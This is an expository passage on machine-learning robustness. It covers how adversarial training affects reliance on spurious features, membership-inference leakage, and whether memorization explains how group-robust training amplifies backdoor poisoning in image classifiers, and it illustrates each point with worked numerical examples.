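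A small example shows why the limit on alterations matters. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both have a value of 1 for a typical positive example. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and a higher total makes the correct answer safer. With an L2 limit of ε, the worst alteration lowers the total by ε times the length of the weight vector. For weights of length 1 and ε = 0.5, using only the core feature leaves a total of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting the weight equally between the features leaves 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91, so the classifier gains by using the spurious feature. For a minority example, whose spurious feature is −1, the equal split gives a total of 0 even without an alteration.

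The worst L∞ perturbation lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If those absolute values sum to 1, both classifiers are left with a total of 0.5, so splitting the weight doesn't help. The classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature only if the spurious feature's value is larger.

In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang identified conditions under which L∞ alterations help instead, in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They simplify adversarial training to two stages. They train a linear classifier on clean data, then use it to alter every training example and train a second classifier on the altered data. They then compare the two on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

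The result depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how easily a classifier can separate the two values of each feature. L∞ alterations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature if the correlation is moderate. If the correlation is very strong, they help when the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious feature and do harm when it is harder to separate.

A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. If a spurious feature has an average strength of 1 but agrees with the label in only 70% of examples, its average signal is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In the table, the alterations are assumed to reduce each feature's average signal by 0.2.

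| Agreement with label | Core signal | Spurious signal | Core ÷ spurious, before | Core ÷ spurious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, equal strength | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 95%, core feature stronger | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 95%, spurious feature stronger | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Reducing both signals by the same amount removes a larger share of the weaker one, so the classifier relies even more on the stronger feature.

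The correlation in Waterbirds is as strong as in the last two rows of the table. If the background is also easier to separate, as the failures of ordinary training suggest, adversarial training would probably reduce accuracy on the worst group. This prediction is uncertain because Wang and colleagues tested only linear models on artificial data with two features. They confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, which creates new alterations at every step. However, they note that separability is hard to measure in real images.

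### Revealing who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that uses a trained model's behaviour to guess whether a particular example was in its training set. It works if the model behaves differently on its training examples than on new ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that adversarial training increases this kind of leakage, because the altered examples it uses are hard and the model memorizes most of them.

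Suppose an adversarially trained model correctly classifies 90% of altered training images but only 50% of altered new images. An attacker who guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model classifies its altered version correctly would identify 90% of the training images and correctly reject 50% of the others. With equal numbers of both, the attacker would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures are invented, but a large gap between training and new images is common when models overfit to adversarial examples.

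*Memorization in deep learning* cites research showing that memorizing atypical examples hardly improves adversarial robustness. If the examples share features with the wrong class, memorizing them can even reduce robustness by blurring the boundary between classes. A waterbird on land is one such example. Combined with Modi and colleagues' finding that minority examples are easier to detect in a finished model, this suggests that small groups could lose more privacy than large ones, although none of these experiments measured how much adversarially trained models leak about each group.

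### Whether memorization explains the side effects

In their survey *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie the side effects that a defence against one risk has on other risks. A defence that makes a model memorize more should then increase the risks that depend on memorization, and one that makes it memorize less should reduce them. The higher privacy leakage from adversarial training fits the conjecture well.

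They also used the conjecture to predict how two pairs of defenses and attacks would interact, neither of which had been studied, and their experiments supported both predictions. One prediction was about how fairness training affects data reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to recover training data from a model. The other was about how publishing explanations of a model's predictions affects distribution inference, in which an attacker tries to learn general properties of the training data, such as the proportion of women in it.

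Amulet, a Python library released in 2025, makes such interactions easier to measure. It gives attacks, defences and metrics a common interface, so a researcher can train a model with one defence and test it against several other risks in the same setting. That would help with disagreements like the one over backdoors, where the studies differ in labels, triggers, budgets and poisoning rates. The library does not show that memorization causes an interaction.

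The evidence on poisoning fits the conjecture less well. Tao and colleagues' poison makes the training data easier to learn and improves accuracy on new images, which does not suggest overfitting. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same patch backdoor survived one kind of alteration but not another. An account based on which features survive training explains both results more directly. *Memorization in deep learning* also names non-robust features, not memorization, as the cause of a model's vulnerability to altered inputs, although it says direct studies are lacking.

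Group-robust training amplifies poison in two steps, and the memorization conjecture explains the selection step better than the other. Just Train Twice mostly selects examples that a longer training run would have to memorize, so the conjecture gives a good reason why it selects both minority examples and, in small attacks, poisoned ones.

It does not explain why the attack succeeds on new images. Memorizing 48 poisoned photographs individually would not lead a model to respond to a white square on a 49th. The backdoor works only if the model learns a rule about the trigger, so the attacker depends on generalization. Gupta and colleagues' attacks on the smallest subgroups often had little effect because this generalization did not occur.

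Manoj and Blum use "memorization" in a sense that does cover such rules. Their memorization capacity is the number of sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily without changing its predictions on normal data. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every clean image, a linear classifier can put any weight on that pixel without affecting its accuracy, so an attacker can use the pixel as a trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that, in their framework, a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the model has this spare capacity for at least one permitted trigger.

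But capacity cannot explain the difference between ordinary training and Just Train Twice, because both can use the same network. Manoj and Blum also assume that the model can fit every training example and that training achieves this fit. Giving the poisoned examples more weight would then make little difference, since the model would already fit them perfectly. Amplification matters when training stops early or strong regularization prevents a perfect fit, and group-robust methods often depend on those conditions. A test of the conjecture would have to measure, at several levels of regularization, both how well the model fits the poisoned training images and how often the trigger works on new images.
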